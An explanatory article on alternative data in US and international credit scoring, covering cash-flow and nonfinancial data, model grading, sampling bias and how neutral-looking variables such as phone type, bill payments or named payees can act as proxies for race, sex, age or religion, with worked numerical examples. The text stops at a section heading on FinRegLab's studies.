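# Alternative data in credit scoring: which data stand in for protected characteristics, and how borrowers can help to find out

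## What is alternative data, and how does it become a credit decision?

Alternative data is information that lenders use to judge borrowers but that isn't normally in a credit bureau file or a loan application. Credit bureaus are companies that collect people's loan and credit card histories, including how many accounts they have, how old those accounts are, how much they owe and whether they paid on time. Scoring companies turn that history into a credit score, a single number that ranks people by how likely they are to default. Defaulting means failing to repay as agreed, and each lender decides what counts as a default, often a certain number of months of missed payments.

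Fintech lenders, which lend or arrange loans mainly through software and online channels, often use alternative data alongside or instead of credit bureau records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Data in Financial Services* (2024). Banks have begun to do the same for small loans. The data include bank transactions, rent payments, phone use and university degrees.

### People without a usable score

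FICO, the company that pioneered credit scoring, will score a person only if their credit file shows one account at least six months old and one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. People with too little history for a reliable score are called thin-file borrowers. The best US count is in Kambara (2025), *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. In December 2020, 2.7% of adults, about 7 million people, had no credit record. Another 9.8% had a record that a standard model could not score, 5.9% because it had no recent activity and 3.9% because it held too little history.

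These numbers replace a widely quoted 2015 estimate that 26 million Americans, or 11% of adults, were "credit invisible" in 2010, meaning they had no credit record. That estimate was too high because the older dataset left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The corrected figure for 2010 is 5.8%.

According to the Congressional Research Service, 46% of people in low-income neighbourhoods have no credit score, compared with 7% in upper-income ones. Both figures predate the CFPB's correction, so the gap between them is more reliable than the figures themselves. A low score can also prevent people from getting credit. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) puts 63 million adults in the subprime range, below 620, and 38 million in the band just above it. Together with the 32 million who have no score, they make up about half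 of all US adults. Some of them would repay reliably if given a loan, and researchers call these people "invisible primes".

Alternative data appeals to lenders because it brings in new customers at a low cost per decision. A $500 loan at 36% a year, repaid in three monthly instalments, earns $30.30 in interest. Paying an employee to read bank statements by hand would soon use that up, whereas software can read them for almost nothing.

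In *Cracking the Credit Code*, Singhal and ElShazly (2026) estimate that 3 billion people lack the credit history they need to borrow and that 1.3 billion adults have no bank account. Many of these people have a mobile phone, and in parts of Africa and South Asia many also have a mobile-money account. Singhal and ElShazly wrote for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for private investment, which invests in lenders in these markets and wants more women who run small businesses to get credit. Their enthusiasm for the data may partly reflect those interests.

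### Three classes of data

The Federal Reserve sorts alternative data into two financial classes and one nonfinancial class.

| Class | What it holds | Examples | Where lenders get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary cash-flow data | Totals and averages of money entering and leaving an account | Average balance, size of direct deposits, age of the account, overdraft history | Monthly bank statements, payment processors |
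| Transaction-level cash-flow data | Single payments, sorted by purpose | Rent, utility bills, discretionary spending, a small firm's sales | Bank accounts, utility companies, landlords |
| Nonfinancial data | Information with no direct link to the applicant's finances | School and field of study, type of smartphone, location, social media posts, online behaviour | Data brokers, phone permissions, social media accounts |

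Much of the nonfinancial class is digital footprint, the traces a person leaves by using a device, an app or a website.

Federal Reserve staff see the most promise in cash-flow data, arguing that its variables closely resemble those in an ordinary credit score. Overdrafts are comparable to missed payments in a borrower's payment history, which makes up 35% of a FICO score. Deposits and average balance roughly correspond to the amount owed (30%), and the age of the bank account to the length of the credit history (15%). Nonfinancial variables, by contrast, can predict repayment even when no one can explain why.

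The classes overlap in practice. Regular airtime top-ups on a prepaid phone, for example, are both a payment record and a phone habit. What counts as "alternative" also depends on the loan. Mortgage lenders have long asked for bank statements, but using them to decide on a loan of a few hundred dollars is new.

Singhal and ElShazly looked at what 448 firms in this business disclose about their data. About 82% mentioned transactions of some kind, about a third mentioned mobile money or digital wallets, a fifth mentioned phone records such as call patterns and SIM age, and under 2% mentioned social media. The figures come from websites and other public material, so they measure what firms advertise. Outsiders mostly cannot check how heavily each model relies on each source.

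### From a bank account to a decision

Suppose a self-employed hairdresser in Ohio who has never borrowed asks an online lender for $500. The credit bureau has no file on her. The lender asks through its app for permission to read her bank account. She agrees, and a data aggregator, a company that fetches account records from banks, sends the lender six months of her transactions. Lenders in the United States generally need a customer to opt in or apply before they use such data, although fintechs also buy data from brokers and use records of their earlier dealings with a customer.

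A model cannot do much with a raw list of several hundred payments, so software first removes duplicates, labels each line (rent, client payment, bank fee) and reduces the list to a few variables. In *Cash Flow Underwriting with Bank Transaction Data*, Ng, Low and Boon (2025) condensed six months of statements from small businesses in Malaysia into ten variables, which covered such things as the regularity of deposits and the volatility of the balance. They do not disclose the exact formulas because of an agreement with the lender that supplied the data.

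Phone records require more interpretation. Firms may treat an old SIM card or steady top-ups as a sign of stable income, and a wide travel radius as a sign of access to markets. Someone had to decide that a wide radius indicates trade, though a person might also travel to visit a sick parent in another town.

Next comes training. The lender takes past loans whose outcome it knows and fits a formula that links the variables to default. Logistic regression is the traditional choice. It adds the weighted variables up to a sum, z, and converts the sum into a probability of default:

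p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose training gave z = −1.0 + 0.6 × (overdrafts in six months) − 0.4 × (months with regular deposits). The weights are made up, but the form is standard. The hairdresser had two overdrafts and regular deposits in five of the six months, so z is −1.8 and her predicted probability of default is 14%. Without the overdrafts it would be just under 5%. Machine-learning models can handle thousands of variables and pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses, but they also produce a predicted risk for each applicant.

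The lender still has to turn 14% into a yes or a no. If a good $500 loan earns $30.30 and a bad one loses the full $500, the lender breaks even at a default probability of 30.30 / 530.30, or 5.7%, before running costs. So it turns the hairdresser down, though it would have approved her without the two overdrafts. Another lender might accept her and charge more. Eshandi, a fintech in Zambia, scores mobile-money users from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer borrowers, and its software automatically approves small loans above 0.9. Many firms are less sophisticated. A lender can apply a fixed rule, such as requiring at least $5 of airtime a month for six months, or have an employee review the model's recommendations.

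The hairdresser can then expect an explanation, because US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal even when the model is a "black box", as the World Bank notes in its guidance on digital credit. Here the reason is easy to find, since the lender can see how much each variable contributes to z. "Overdraft history" would be accurate, but it would leave out why the overdrafts happened, which the account records may not show.

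### How lenders grade a model

The usual grade for a model is AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. For example, a model might give predicted risks of 30% and 12% to two past borrowers who defaulted, and 15%, 8% and 4% to three who repaid. Of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model has the order right in five and wrong in one (12% against 15%), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

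AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving all five predictions would leave the AUC at 0.83, although a lender who believed the new numbers would expect half the losses. AUC also covers the whole pool of borrowers, so a model can rank one group well and another badly without the overall figure showing it.

Bank data can improve predictions a great deal by this measure. Ng and colleagues studied 611 applicants, 93 of whom had a history of default. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.672 with the application form alone, 0.821 with bank data alone and 0.850 with both. The sample is small, with only 56 defaulters in the training data, and an application form alone is a weak baseline.

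Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested how much bank-account data adds to full credit bureau files in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology. They joined the two sets of records and checked predictions against what happened on accounts that people opened in 2018 and 2019. Adding bank data to the bureau data raised the AUC of a logistic regression from 0.865 to 0.868. Switching from logistic regression to machine learning, with bureau data alone, raised it by 0.018, and making both changes raised it by 0.020. If a lender accepted everyone with a predicted risk below 3%, adding bank data would raise the approval rate from 65.2% to 65.7%, and making both changes would raise it to 68.2%.

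The two studies differ in country, borrowers and method, but their results are compatible if bank data matter most when a lender knows little else about the borrower. That is plausible, and it is the main argument for alternative data, but Zhao and Cochran could not confirm it. Their sample leaned towards people with good scores and higher incomes and included few people with thin credit files, who stand to gain most. They believe a better sample would have shown larger gains, but concede that they cannot be certain.

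### Applicants whose outcome nobody sees

Thin-file borrowers are also likely to be scarce in lenders' own records, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its next model is then trained on the people whom the last model approved.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could measure the damage because Monedo, a fintech that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally refuse. Monedo counted a loan as bad after three consecutive months of delinquency. Of the 39,579 loans it granted in the usual way, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the loans in the random sample. It is not known how many of the 18,047 applicants it refused would have defaulted.

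This gap distorts how models are graded. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model on granted loans alone, the AUC was off by about 0.12 from its true value in the random sample, roughly a quarter of the range between guessing and perfection. The error fell to about 0.01 when they simulated outcomes for refused applicants at the rates an earlier model predicted, repeated this many times and averaged the results.

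Repairing the model itself proved harder. Training on the assumption that every refused applicant would have defaulted cut the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668, so many of them must have been creditworthy. The best method, which adds guessed outcomes for a careful selection of refused applicants, reached only 0.817. Approving applicants at random gives the cleanest evidence, but two thirds of those loans failed, and few lenders will want to take those losses. The Federal Reserve also warns that many models using alternative data have not yet been through a full business cycle, so how they would rank people in a downturn is unknown.

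### Two kinds of discrimination

The law forbids or limits treating people differently in lending because of protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, sex or age. Even if a model leaves these traits out, other variables can carry the same information.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, or because of a proxy the lender uses in its place. The evidence can be overt, such as a written policy, or comparative, when a lender treated similar applicants from different groups differently. The FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, listed both in its manual for examiners.

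Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A cutoff on overdrafts could qualify if it turned away far more applicants from one ethnic group and a milder rule would have predicted default just as well. According to Bank Director, two federal bank regulators stopped looking for disparate impact in 2025.

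## How can a neutral-looking variable stand in for race, sex or age?

When a lender deletes race, sex and age from a model's data, researchers call the approach "fairness through unawareness". Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that it fails because other data, such as the name on a CV or a browsing history, can reveal a person's gender. A variable that carries information about a protected characteristic, alone or combined with other variables, is called a proxy.

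Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, distinguish two senses of "proxy" that are often confused. Proxy capacity is how well someone could predict the protected characteristic from the variable, while proxy use is how much the variable changes the model's predictions. A lender with a photo of every applicant could probably predict their skin colour, but the photos have no proxy use if the credit model doesn't draw on them.

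A variable can also be a nearly perfect stand-in for a protected characteristic for some people and a weak one for others. In the US census data that Weerts and colleagues examined, one column records each person's relationship to the head of the household. "Husband" covers 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" covers 2,328 women and three men. But "not in family" covers 6,713 men and 5,870 women, so the column is a poor guide to sex for people in that group.

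### A phone that predicts default only through the group

Suppose a lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two groups. The default rate was 10% in the first group and 20% in the second. Some borrowers own a particular type of phone. Within each group, owners and non-owners default at the same rate, so owning the phone has no bearing on repayment. But 20% of the first group own the phone, compared with 80% of the second.

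| | First group | Second group | Default rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 200 people, 20 defaults | 800 people, 160 defaults | 180 / 1,000 = 18% |
| Non-owners | 800 people, 80 defaults | 200 people, 40 defaults | 120 / 1,000 = 12% |

A model trained without the group column will predict 18% for owners of the phone and 12% for everyone else. Those predictions are right on average and will remain so for new borrowers from the same population, so an accuracy check gives the lender no reason to remove the phone variable. If the lender put the group column back, the phone would no longer affect the prediction, which would be 10% or 20% depending only on the person's group.

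Suppose the lender loses the full $500 on every default and charges just enough interest to break even. At a default probability of p, the interest is 500 × p / (1 − p) dollars.

| Borrowers | Number | Actual default rate | Predicted | Interest at the actual rate | Interest charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, owners | 200 | 10% | 18% | $56 | $110 |
| First group, non-owners | 800 | 10% | 12% | $56 | $68 |
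| Second group, owners | 800 | 20% | 18% | $125 | $110 |
| Second group, non-owners | 200 | 20% | 12% | $125 | $68 |

The 200 owners in the first group are hurt most, because they pay about twice what their group's record would justify. The 200 non-owners in the second group benefit most, and the second group as a whole gets a discount by this measure.

That comparison assumes a lender that openly sets prices by group, which the law is meant to prevent. The fairer comparison is with a lender that ignores both the group and the phone, predicts 15% for everyone and charges everyone $88. Compared with what that lender charges, 800 of the 1,000 people in the second group pay $22 more because of a phone that has nothing to do with whether they repay. The second group's average predicted risk rises from 15% to 16.8%, and the first group's falls to 13.2%. By using the phone, the model reproduces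 3.6 points of the 10-point difference between the groups.

If the lender made yes-or-no decisions with a cutoff at 15%, it would approve 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. It would also turn away 200 people with a 10% risk and accept 200 with a 20% risk.

### Variables that also bear on repayment

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases like the phone, in which a variable is useful to a firm at least partly because of its link to a protected group. Financial firms discriminated this way deliberately when they refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. A model can also discriminate by proxy without anyone intending it or noticing.

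Prince and Schwarcz ask whether the variable would still predict the outcome once the model took the protected characteristic into account. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to get better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer knew everyone's genes, membership would probably add nothing to the prediction, so it is a proxy for genetic information. The higher price would also fall mainly on Black customers. But membership would presumably predict claims just as well among people of the same race, so Prince and Schwarcz treat the racial gap as disparate impact, not proxy discrimination.

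Suppose the second group in the phone example defaults more because more of its members have irregular incomes. People with steady incomes default at 5% and people with irregular ones at 25%, whichever group they belong to. A quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second have irregular incomes, which produces the default rates of 10% and 20% above. If the lender adds a column for income regularity, the phone no longer helps the model predict default, provided that phone ownership is unrelated to income within each group.

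Income regularity is related both to the group and to the ability to repay. Using it widens the gap in average predicted risk from 3.6 points to the full 10. With the cutoff still at 15%, the lender would approve 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, almost the same split as with the phone. But everyone approved now has a 5% risk of default, whereas those approved on the basis of their phone defaulted at 12%. Approval rates by group would barely distinguish the two models, although only income regularity affects repayment.

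Prince and Schwarcz would call the phone an indirect proxy. The group predicts default only because it stands in for something the lender could have measured and didn't. They describe two other types:

- **Opaque:** nobody can yet measure the real cause, or nobody fully understands it. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and car insurers long had no good measure of care, so a model barred from using sex would look for substitutes for it. Sensors that record sudden braking may change that.
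- **Causal:** the protected trait itself produces the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. No additional data will make the trait irrelevant, and a model denied the genetic test will make use of whatever reveals it, such as visits to a support group's website.

The types often occur together, and Prince and Schwarcz concede that telling them apart in a real model is extremely hard. The distinction still matters for alternative data, because more data can make a model rely less on proxies or more. A good record of income can make an indirect proxy redundant. But if the real cause stays unmeasured, each new variable may help the model infer a borrower's group.

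Many real variables have some predictive power of their own and some that comes only from their correlation with group membership. Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring models that keep only the variable's own predictive power. One way to build such a model is to include the group column when estimating the weights, then score every applicant as if they belonged to the same average group. In the phone example, everyone would get 15%. The lender must know which group its past borrowers belonged to, information that fairness through unawareness discards.

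### Harmless variables in combination

Weerts and colleagues use the term "complex proxy" for a set of variables that reveals a protected characteristic only when used together. Their example is a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Suppose a lender's data include 400 former pupils of the school, 100 from the boys-only years and 300 from later years, and half of the later group are women. Having attended the school is weak evidence of sex, since 62.5% of the 400 are men, and age alone may be no evidence. Together, school and age show with certainty that the 100 older pupils are men, and a model that can split applicants by school and then by age will pick them out. An analyst could add a column for "attended a single-sex school" and check it, but might never think to do so without knowing the school's history, which people from the town might well know.

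Weak clues also add up, even when no such explanation links them to a group. Suppose a variable lets someone guess which of two equal-sized groups a person belongs to with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 11 such variables, choosing the group that most of them point to is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. This assumes that the variables are independent of each other within each group. Real variables overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but a fintech model may have thousands of them.

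Deleting suspicious columns one by one is therefore a weak defence, and Prince and Schwarcz expect models to settle on less intuitive substitutes. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, would compare whole models instead. A decision tool would pass his legal test if it had the weakest total proxy power among the alternatives, and lawmakers could set caps as they learned more. Looking at the total makes sense when the harm comes from combinations of variables. But if proxy power means how well a variable reveals the group, the measure is too crude to use alone. In the example above, the phone identifies a person's group 80% of the time and income regularity 75% of the time. They would score about the same, although only income regularity has anything to do with repayment.

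### When a better model widens the gap without inferring race

Machine learning can change how groups fare even if it infers nothing about them. Suppose a lender sorts 300 borrowers into three classes of 100 by how much their income swings from month to month. Actual default rates are 5% for small swings, 6% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. A simple model that fits a straight line predicts 2.5%, 11% and 19.5%. It overestimates the default rate for medium swings and underestimates the other two, while a flexible model predicts all three correctly.

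The same borrowers also fall into two groups of 150. The first has 30 people with small swings, 90 with medium and 30 with large. The second has 70, 10 and 70. Within each class, both groups default at the same rate. The straight line gives both groups an average predicted risk of 11%, while the flexible model gives the first group 9% and the second 13%. The second group is worse off because the flexible model corrects an error that happened to favour people with small or large swings, not because it uses any variable as a stand-in for the group.

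In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two effects in US mortgage data. They call the first flexibility and the second triangulation, in which a model infers an excluded characteristic from the variables it has. They predicted default with traditional and machine-learning models, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

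To find the cause, Fuster and colleagues also gave race to the models. If machine learning did better mainly by inferring race, telling the older model each borrower's race should produce much of the same improvement. It produced little, so they attribute the wider gaps mainly to flexibility. This test can count an effect of flexibility as inference. In the income example, adding the group column to the straight-line model would also move the two averages to 9% and 13%. Because that error would exaggerate the role of inference, the small improvement makes their finding more convincing for mortgages. The finding may not carry over to phone or location data, which probably hold many more clues to who a person is.

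### False labels and noisy records

Removing proxies also does not correct errors in the outcomes that the model learns to predict. Ceccon and colleagues call these errors label bias when the recorded outcomes, or labels, are biased against a vulnerable group. In lending, this could happen if staff gave some customers extra time to pay but immediately recorded others as defaulters.

In the phone example, both groups could really default at 10%, with the lender recording 20% for the second only because of its own past practices. Every number in the first table would stay the same. The model would again predict 18% and 12%, and it would score just as well against the lender's records, but the whole difference between the groups would be false. Dropping the phone would spread the error evenly, with a prediction of 15% for people whose real risk is 10%. But the lender is unlikely to drop income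 regularity too, and if the groups differ in that, some of the false difference will remain in the predictions.

An accurate label can also reflect past treatment. If a lender charged one group more for years, the higher repayments may have pushed some people into default. Those defaults would be recorded correctly, but they would be a poor guide to how the same people would cope with fairly priced loans.

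Ceccon and colleagues tested how such problems interact by altering the training data in seven datasets, including one on German credit applicants. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, introduced label bias by changing some or all of its good outcomes to bad ones, and made proxies stronger or weaker by adding an artificial column or deleting the most revealing real ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Leaving people out of the training data did less harm than researchers usually assume, but label bias combined with proxies could do far more. This fits the phone example, since a model can single out a group because of false records only if something in the data identifies that group. The experiments don't measure how common label bias is among lenders.

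Records can also be accurate but uninformative. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and half of each is safe, with a 5% risk of default, and half is risky, with a 25% risk. The first group has thick credit files, which classify people correctly 90% of the time. The second has thin files, which are right 70% of the time. Among people whose files look safe, the default rate is 7% in the first group (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%) and 11% in the second. A lender that considers file thickness and accepts only risks below 10% will approve half of the first group and nobody from the second, although both have the same number of safe borrowers. If it ignores thickness, it will predict a 9% risk for everyone whose file looks safe and approve half of each group, but it will still refuse 30% of the safe people in the second group, compared with 10% in the first.

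Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found this kind of imbalance in the United States. Credit scores were noisier predictors of default for groups that lenders have historically underserved, mainly because their credit files held less useful information, not because the scoring models fitted those groups badly. They conclude that this noise is an important cause of unequal access to mortgages. Deleting variables can't fix the problem and may make it worse. The remedy is better information about people with thin credit files, which is the strongest fairness argument for alternative data. But a new variable that reduces the noise may also reveal a borrower's group and so act as a proxy for it.

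### Does a variable need a causal link to repayment?

US regulators have tended to ask whether alternative data have a sensible connection, or "nexus", to creditworthiness, but they have described that nexus in different ways. Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, report that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, refers to a "concrete" nexus. One Federal Reserve official called for a "sufficient" nexus, another for an "obvious" one, and a Federal Trade Commission official for a "logical" one. Kesari and Verstraete warn that courts often treat different adjectives as different tests, although the officials may all have meant much the same thing.

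Their main objection is that people can invent a plausible story for almost any correlation once they have seen it. A Canadian credit executive found that people who bought cheap, generic motor oil were more likely to miss card payments. This could be because buyers of expensive oil are conscientious, or because they come from rich families that drive expensive cars, in which case the oil is a sign of inherited wealth. They also argue that even familiar inputs, such as the length of a credit history, rest more on strong correlations and appealing stories than on proof of causation.

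Kesari and Verstraete want regulators to test whether a model predicts repayment, whom it harms, and whether borrowers can game it by changing the measured behaviour without becoming better able to repay. They cite the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who argues that checking a model's inputs can't prevent disparate impact and that protected characteristics should be available in training so that outcomes can be evaluated properly.

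Other scholars want to keep intuition as a safeguard. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model relies on musical taste, which happens to correlate with a protected group. If nobody can explain what music has to do with the job, they would presume that the model is really relying on group membership. Pauline Kim discusses a finding that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in the job. She thinks using this link should be illegal if no one can explain it and its use harms a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz also list requiring a causal connection as one of the remedies that might work.

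The phone is a hard case for both camps. It would pass a test of prediction, because owners default more often. It could also pass a test of intuition, because someone could easily suggest that people who choose that phone are careless with money. But the difference disappears when a tester compares owners with non-owners in the same group, which shows that the phone is standing in for group membership. This comparison requires much less than proof of causation, and it fits the testing that Kesari and Verstraete recommend, as long as the tester has data on group membership. Presuming the worst about unexplained variables, as Grimmelmann and Westreich do, makes most sense when those data are missing.

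A real causal link doesn't settle whether a lender should use a variable. The CFPB tried in January 2025 to keep medical debt out of credit reports. Bankers dispute its view that such debt has little predictive value, but Kesari and Verstraete think the decision rested mainly on a judgement that people shouldn't lose access to credit because they fall ill. They raise the same question about marital status. Single people may be riskier borrowers because they have fewer relatives to help with a repayment, but Kesari and Verstraete think the public should decide whether loans should depend on having family who can help.

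## What do bank transactions and bill payments reveal besides ability to repay?

A bank account often shows whether a borrower has relatives who help out, because their transfers appear in it. Each line of a statement has a date, an amount, a direction (in or out) and a description, which may name an employer, a shop or a landlord. The dates and amounts alone can show how much money someone has and when it arrives. The descriptions can also reveal where that person worships or sees a doctor.

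Only some of these links rest on measurements. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) measured how well people's purchases identify their race, sex and income. Zhao and Cochran measured how approval rates for different groups changed when lenders' models included bank data. The links to religion, national origin, pregnancy and health described below are plausible inferences from what a bank statement contains.

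### Balances and regular income

Zhao and Cochran built their first set of variables without reading any transaction descriptions. They divided a person's balance by their typical monthly outgoings to estimate how many months the money would last. They also divided typical outgoings by typical income, counted the days an account was overdrawn and compared its latest balance with its average. All of these are directly relevant to whether someone can afford a repayment.

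According to Troutman Pepper's *CFPB Releases Blog Post Favoring Use of Self-Reported Cash Flow Data*, the CFPB linked people's answers about their finances in its 2019 Making Ends Meet survey to their credit files. It suggested that cash flow may give lenders a better picture of ability to repay than a credit score does. The CFPB did not have these people's bank records, so this is only indirect support for using such records.

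Income gives some information about a person's race. In Zhao and Cochran's sample, 17% of Black and Hispanic borrowers received $51,000 or less in their accounts over a year, compared with 11% of white borrowers. In a pool with equal numbers from both groups, guessing "Black or Hispanic" for everyone at or below that line and "white" for everyone above it would be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Exact income would reveal more than a single cutoff does. The link may also be stronger among ordinary applicants, since this sample leaned towards the better-off. The race data are uncertain because the credit bureau inferred each person's race.

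The regularity of income is harder to define than its level. Zhao and Cochran counted payments as recurring if each was over $50 and similar ones came weekly, fortnightly or monthly, with at least three in some three-month period. Payments were similar if they had the same amount or the same source. The lender in the earlier example credited the Ohio hairdresser with regular deposits in five months out of six. But under Zhao and Cochran's rule, she would have no recurring income if her clients each paid $45 on whatever day they came in, even if her monthly total barely changed.

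A salary that stops for three months and then resumes could mean parental leave, illness or a layoff, so a gap in income is a plausible but weak clue to sex or health. The age of an account is a clue to its holder's age, and sometimes a strong one, because someone who has had a current account for 15 years is very unlikely to be 20 years old.

### Overdrafts

An overdraft shows that someone ran out of money on a particular day, but the resulting fees also depend on the bank. Zhao and Cochran searched transaction descriptions for phrases such as "NSF FEE" (non-sufficient funds). Because banks differ widely in how often they retry a payment and how much they charge, Zhao and Cochran counted the days with such fees and ignored how many there were or how large they were.

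Suppose two customers are each $20 short when the same bill arrives. The first customer's bank tries the payment three times that day and charges three fees, while the second customer's bank tries once and charges one. Counting fees would make the first customer look three times as bad, while counting days with a fee would treat them alike. A third customer who is also $20 short may show no overdraft at all if their bank covers the shortfall from a linked savings account.

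Overdrafts can also depend partly on when a benefit agency pays. Someone whose rent goes out on the 1st and whose benefits arrive on the 3rd could overdraw every month and still pay every bill. US lending law protects people whose income comes from public assistance, so a variable that singled them out would be legally problematic as well as unfair.

Zhao and Cochran's results don't show how often this happens, because they report results by group for whole models, not for single variables. An overall result that looks harmless could hide an effect of overdrafts on one group.

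### Rent, utility and phone bills

For people who have never borrowed, monthly bills are the closest equivalent to loan repayments, but landlords and utility companies often don't report them to credit bureaus. Zhao and Cochran used several definitions of a person's obligations. The narrowest covered loans and rent, and wider ones added utilities and insurance, then cheques and card payments, and finally all outgoings. The narrow definitions identify real obligations more reliably but miss many of them.

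A bill payment can be missing from a person's bank records for many reasons. Someone with no rent payments may own their home, live with their parents or pay the landlord in cash. If one of three flatmates pays the landlord, the other two appear only to be sending money to a friend. A woman whose electricity bill is paid from her husband's account has no record of paying it, however carefully she manages the household's money. A model that gives higher scores for bill payments would favour the partner whose account is used, which makes bill payments a plausible proxy for sex and marital status.

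The $50 minimum for recurring payments has a similar effect. It keeps trivial transfers out of the data, but it also drops a $30 phone plan that someone has paid on time for two years. People on tight budgets are more likely to have such plans, and a lender would want to know about their payment record.

Bills that do appear can also indicate a borrower's race or national origin. Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than white Americans to own their homes, so rent payments are probably correlated with race. A phone plan with cheap calls to one country suggests that the borrower has family there, and so perhaps indicates their national origin.

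### Spending categories

Data aggregators usually sort transactions into categories before a lender sees them. The aggregator in Zhao and Cochran's study used 64 categories, including salary, refund, rent and loan payment, and assigned them with models it had built from millions of transactions. Because the labels are predictions, some will be wrong.

Some transaction categories indicate a protected characteristic almost directly. Zhao and Cochran sensibly counted retirement benefits as regular income, but most people who receive them are older. A category for public assistance would be just as direct. Spending categories tend to be more ambiguous. Regular childcare payments show a large fixed cost, which matters for repayment, and also suggest that the borrower has young children.

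A lender can score cash flow without most of this detail. Zhao and Cochran's logistic regressions typically used only 10 to 20 variables, such as low balances, the stability of deposits, recent outgoings and debt relative to income. With bank data alone, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.799 for a machine-learning model that could draw on all 1,976 bank variables. Logistic regression therefore achieved about 94% of the machine-learning model's improvement over guessing.

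This is encouraging for lenders who want simple models, but it doesn't show how much the most revealing data would add. Many of the 1,976 variables repeat the same measure for a different type of account or a different period. The published descriptions cover balances, income, obligations and similar items, but not donations or clinic visits.

### Named merchants and payees

A payee's name is the most revealing part of a statement. Many revealing payments also have some bearing on repayment, so a lender could defend using them. All the links in this table are plausible.

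| Entry on the statement | Why it might matter for repayment | What it may disclose | How the inference can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment to a church or mosque | Leaves less money to spare, though the donor can pause it | Religion | The payment is for a nursery on the premises |
| Transfers through a remittance company | Relatives abroad may need more in a crisis | National origin | The borrower is paying a foreign supplier |
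| Maternity clothes and a prenatal clinic | Costs will rise and income may fall | Pregnancy, and so sex | The expectant mother's partner is paying |
| Repeated payments to a specialist clinic | The medical costs may continue | Health, and perhaps age | The patient is the borrower's parent |
| Deposits from a benefit agency | Income may be modest but steady | Public assistance, age | The borrower receives the money on behalf of a relative |

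Someone who knows the borrower could correct any of the errors in the last column, but a model would treat them as ordinary cases.

Purchases with no obvious connection to a group can be almost as informative when a model combines them. Bertrand and Kamenica used a yearly US survey that asks thousands of yes-or-no questions about the products and brands people buy, use or own, such as whether the household has used Grey Poupon mustard in the last six months. They trained models on 70% of the respondents and tested them on the rest. Each test had equal numbers from the two groups, so guessing a respondent's group would be right half the time.

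| What the models had to tell apart | Accuracy from consumer behaviour |
|---|---|
| White and non-white respondents | About 79% in 1992, rising to about 87% in 2016 |
| Top and bottom quarters by household income | 85% to 89%, with no trend |
| Men and women | Almost perfect in every year |

Answers about personal care and makeup were enough to predict a person's sex, but predicting race took more information. Owning a pet and using baking supplies were among the signs that someone was white, as were possessions such as a washing machine, which may reflect higher incomes. Models that combined thousands of answers predicted a person's income group much more accurately than the best single brand in 2016, the iPhone, which did so correctly 69.8% of the time.

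An accuracy of 87% is less impressive when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are non-white and the model is right 87% of the time for both groups. It would label 278 applicants as non-white, but 104 of them, more than a third, would be white. A credit model could still treat the two groups very differently on average without correctly identifying each applicant's race.

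Bank statements also differ from the survey in that a $62 card payment to a supermarket doesn't show whether the customer bought mustard. People may also use things they seldom buy. Bertrand and Kamenica checked their results against a panel of households that scanned the barcodes on their shopping. In 2004, 76% of women in the survey said they used lipstick or lip gloss, but only 21% of women in the barcode panel had bought lipstick. The barcode data therefore didn't identify sex perfectly, although they identified single people's race about as well as the survey did.

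So purchases alone can reveal race when the data name each product. Bank statements usually name only the shop, but they also include payments to churches, clinics and relatives, which barcode data leave out. They could be better or worse guides to race than the survey, so the 87% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for them. It does show that ordinary spending has high proxy capacity. The best place to look for proxy use is in lending results.

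### Who gained and who lost in FinRegLab's studies

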